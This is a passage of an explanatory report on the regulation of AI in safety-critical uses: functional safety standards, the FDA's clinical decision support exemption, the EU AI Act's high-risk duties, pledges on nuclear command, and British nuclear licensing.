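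The extra requirements for class II are still in preparation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report from 2024, describes methods such as keeping an AI component within fixed constraints or switching to another component when it fails, but it does not set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* outlines a planned specification that will set them for both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to the railway software standard that would give examples of where AI could be useful in work that is not critical to safety.

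Developers complain that such advice holds back useful technology, and the Analog Devices engineer thought the benefits of AI might become so great that the advice would have to change. The argument for caution is that the old methods may not work on new systems. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) calls it an open question how engineers can verify machine-learning components in safety-critical applications. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) explains that traditional safety engineering assumes predictable behaviour, well-defined surroundings and a responsible human who can take over. It gives the example of an AI emergency braking system, which is meant for moments when the driver may no longer be able to prevent the accident, so the driver cannot be the fallback.

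### Software that a professional can check

In December 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinical software from the rules for medical devices. Whether software qualifies depends partly on whether its user can check its advice. Software outside the exemption can still be sold, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it and may require its maker to obtain clearance or approval first.

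FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as the waveform of a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
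- It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

For the last criterion, FDA recommends that developers state which patients the program is for, what data it needs and how it reaches its recommendations. They should also describe the data it is based on and the results of clinical tests, and the program should show when a patient's data are missing. These recommendations are not binding, and a developer can use another approach that lets the professional review the basis for the advice.

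FDA does not think that software for urgent decisions can meet the last criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. It also warns that people rely too much on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure. One of its examples of a regulated device is nearly our chest-pain case: a program that uses reported ST-segment changes and blood tests to identify patients who may be having an infarct.

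By this reasoning, Green and Mehr's tree would also be a device as software, though a hospital could print it on a card and avoid the software rules. The FDA treats urgency as a sign that nobody can check the advice. That is reasonable for a model with thousands of probabilities, but less so for a very short list of questions that a doctor can check in seconds.

The restrictions apply differently to the two common types of hospital software described earlier. A warning that a patient is allergic to penicillin can be exempt, but a program that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sounds an alarm counts as a device.

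### Three programs under the American test

Suppose a family doctor sees a patient who has lost weight. The decision is not urgent, and the program ranks three options: refer the patient to a specialist, order more blood tests, or see the patient again in two weeks. The program uses only symptoms, age and ordinary test results, so it should meet the first three criteria whichever method it uses, but the last criterion is harder to meet.

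| Method | Could it be exempt? | What the doctor would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes | The probabilities, their sources and the utilities that decide the ranking |
| Arguments | Yes, probably most easily | The arguments, the guidelines behind them and the rule that combines them |
| Language model that ranks the options itself | Probably not | What data it used, how it was tested and which facts really influenced its answer |

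Suppose the expected utility program puts the chance of cancer at 4% and counts a missed cancer as 50 times as bad as a needless referral. If the only choice is whether to refer the patient, the threshold is 1/51, about 2%, so the program recommends a referral. A doctor who thinks 20 times is more reasonable would have a threshold of 1/21, about 5%, and would not refer the patient. If the program shows her only the 4%, she cannot review the basis for its advice, because she cannot see that it counted a missed cancer as 50 times as bad.

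A model with thousands of numbers is not necessarily excluded. The FDA wants developers to avoid overloading users and to show the information that matters most to the decision, which sensitivity analysis can identify. Heckerman's Pathfinder might also meet the first criterion, since a pathologist examines the tissue and enters her observations into the program. A version that analysed the microscope images itself would be a device, even if it explained its advice well.

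The argument-based program is similar to one of FDA's examples of exempt software, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure according to clinical guidelines. FDA's example shows how the patient matches the guideline criteria and whether any expected information is missing. A PROforma system can do much the same, but the doctor would also need to know how it combines its arguments, including what any weights mean.

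No rule excludes a language model because of its technique, and FDA lists AI and machine learning among the methods a developer might describe. However, FDA gives the example of a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, that suggests what to do after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent and the users have the right training, but the program is still a device because doctors are not told clearly what information it uses, whether the training data resemble their own patients, or which facts most influenced its advice.

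A general language model has the same three problems, usually in a worse form. It can list the facts that influenced its answer, but the list may be wrong. Its developer might do better to give it a narrower task, such as finding passages in current guidelines that match the patient's record, which the doctor could then check. The model could also collect facts for a program that uses stored arguments, provided the doctor can see and correct those facts.

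The exemption does not guarantee good advice. Doctors can use an exempt program without FDA approval, so a program with clear but poor arguments could reach patients more easily than an accurate program that nobody can explain. The law relies on doctors to notice the mistakes, but the experiments on over-reliance suggest they often will not. FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the advice, but it does not require every developer to show that users do review it. There is no clear evidence yet that the exemption has made patients safer or less safe.

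### Objections to the American rules

Developers want a clearer boundary between regulated and unregulated software. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that FDA still has not defined a time-critical decision. In FDA's examples, a program that predicts the long-term risk of heart disease can escape regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours cannot. The examples don't cover the cases in between, so a developer whose program predicts events within a week has to guess whether it is regulated.

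Covington also notes that the guidance deals only with software for professionals. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device, although other FDA policies exempt some low-risk products from enforcement. Tebbutt's imagined home computer would therefore not qualify for the clinical exemption.

In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) criticise FDA for not asking for public comments before it first issued the revised guidance on 6 January, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. FDA issued the guidance to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Patients and doctors therefore had no formal opportunity to object before the rules changed.

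The FDA asked for comments on generative AI in August 2026 and published a paper that sets no requirements. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two ideas in the paper. One is to base the level of scrutiny on how serious the medical decision is and how independently the program acts. The other is to assess a program's competence somewhat as medical schools assess trainee doctors, with standard tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

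Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health-care providers and manufacturers sent hundreds of comments. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging programs by their independence and the consequences of a mistake. It warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, and it wants the FDA to leave alone software that does not legally count as a device.

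According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA has given two generative AI programs that draft chest X-ray reports a status that speeds up development and review but does not confer approval. Both programs analyse images, so they would be devices even if a radiologist could check every word.

### High-risk uses in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. Its list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage systems and safety components in the management of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. AI in some products covered by EU safety law can also be high-risk.

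Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Even with these duties in place, a doctor treating a dying patient may have too little time to oversee the system properly.

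The technique still matters because the Act applies only to systems that count as AI. These include machine learning and programs that draw inferences from stored knowledge, but not software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act would probably cover Fox's argument-based programs but might not cover Green and Mehr's tree. A hospital could therefore have different legal duties for two programs that sort the same patients.

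The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the amended dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Until then, nobody can observe whether the duties reduce harm, although some companies may be changing their products in advance.

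The same amendments, which EU lawmakers presented as simpler and friendlier to innovation, removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The stated reason was to avoid duplicating the EU's machinery law. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that that law contains no equivalent duties for AI. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add them. Manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, but Social Europe argues that standards cannot replace legal protection.

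Social Europe describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI system should brake before a collision. A worker steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise him, and the driver brakes just in time. Because there is no record, nobody can tell afterwards whether the fault was in the sensors, the training data or the AI system. If the driver had been slower, investigators might have blamed him for a failure he could not have predicted. The gap leaves the system neither accountable nor controllable in a case where seconds matter.

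### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 2022, Britain, France and the United States pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Both statements rule out a program that launches missiles by itself, but allow the missile-warning program described earlier to report an attack. The 2022 pledge covers more because it also mentions the actions that inform the decision. Issuing a warning is one such action, so people should be involved in assessing the warning as well as in deciding how to respond.

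Neither statement specifies how much time people must have or requires them to check a second source such as radar. A president who approved a launch after two minutes because a program had reported that an attack was almost certain would still be making the decision. Human control protects against a false alarm only if somebody has the time and knowledge to doubt the alarm.

These political pledges are not treaties, and they give no outside inspector access to the software. A government could break one secretly, so the absence of a known violation is little evidence that they work. Supporters of tighter rules can argue for a binding agreement with minimum times and independent sources. Military planners can reply that inspections would expose secrets, and that a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want a response that does not depend on them. These are reasons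 a binding agreement would be difficult, but they do not make automatic retaliation safe.

### Case-by-case approval in British nuclear power

Britain has no general ban on AI in civil nuclear power. The operator of a nuclear site needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and justify its safety arrangements. To use an AI program that affects safety, it must make a convincing case for that program in that place.

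ONR's advisory report *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) concludes that the regulator's basic principles are strong but that inspectors need further guidance to apply them to AI. The main difficulty is that machine learning is often opaque. Engineers may not be able to follow how a program reached a decision, and even thorough tests can miss a fault that lies between two test cases.

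For computer-based safety systems, ONR normally wants the operator to show that its developers followed good practice at every stage, and wants independent specialists to test or analyse the finished system. The specialists can read every rule in a small rule-based program, but good practice during development does not reveal exactly what a neural network has learned, so the safety case for a network has to rely more on the independent tests.

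The report assumes that an AI program stops learning before the operator installs it. A program that continues to learn might adapt better to new conditions, but could also become unsafe after the regulator has accepted it. The same problem arises if a supplier updates a language model. Case-by-case approval therefore needs a rule for which changes require a new assessment.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on what the program does. The report suggests that AI could warn an operator when safety systems may be under stress. If a conventional system would still shut down the reactor, a missed warning need not be a disaster. The case would be much harder to make if the program replaced the conventional system. Inspectors should also consider whether operators would watch their instruments less carefully once they had the program, because a missed warning would then matter more.

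This flexibility creates problems for developers and the public. Developers cannot know in advance exactly how much evidence will be enough, and may have to make a new case for each site. The public has to rely on inspectors who understand a technology that is changing quickly, which is partly why the report recommends new guidance on data and more research. The system's effect is hard to measure because operators who expect a program to fail the assessment will probably never propose it.
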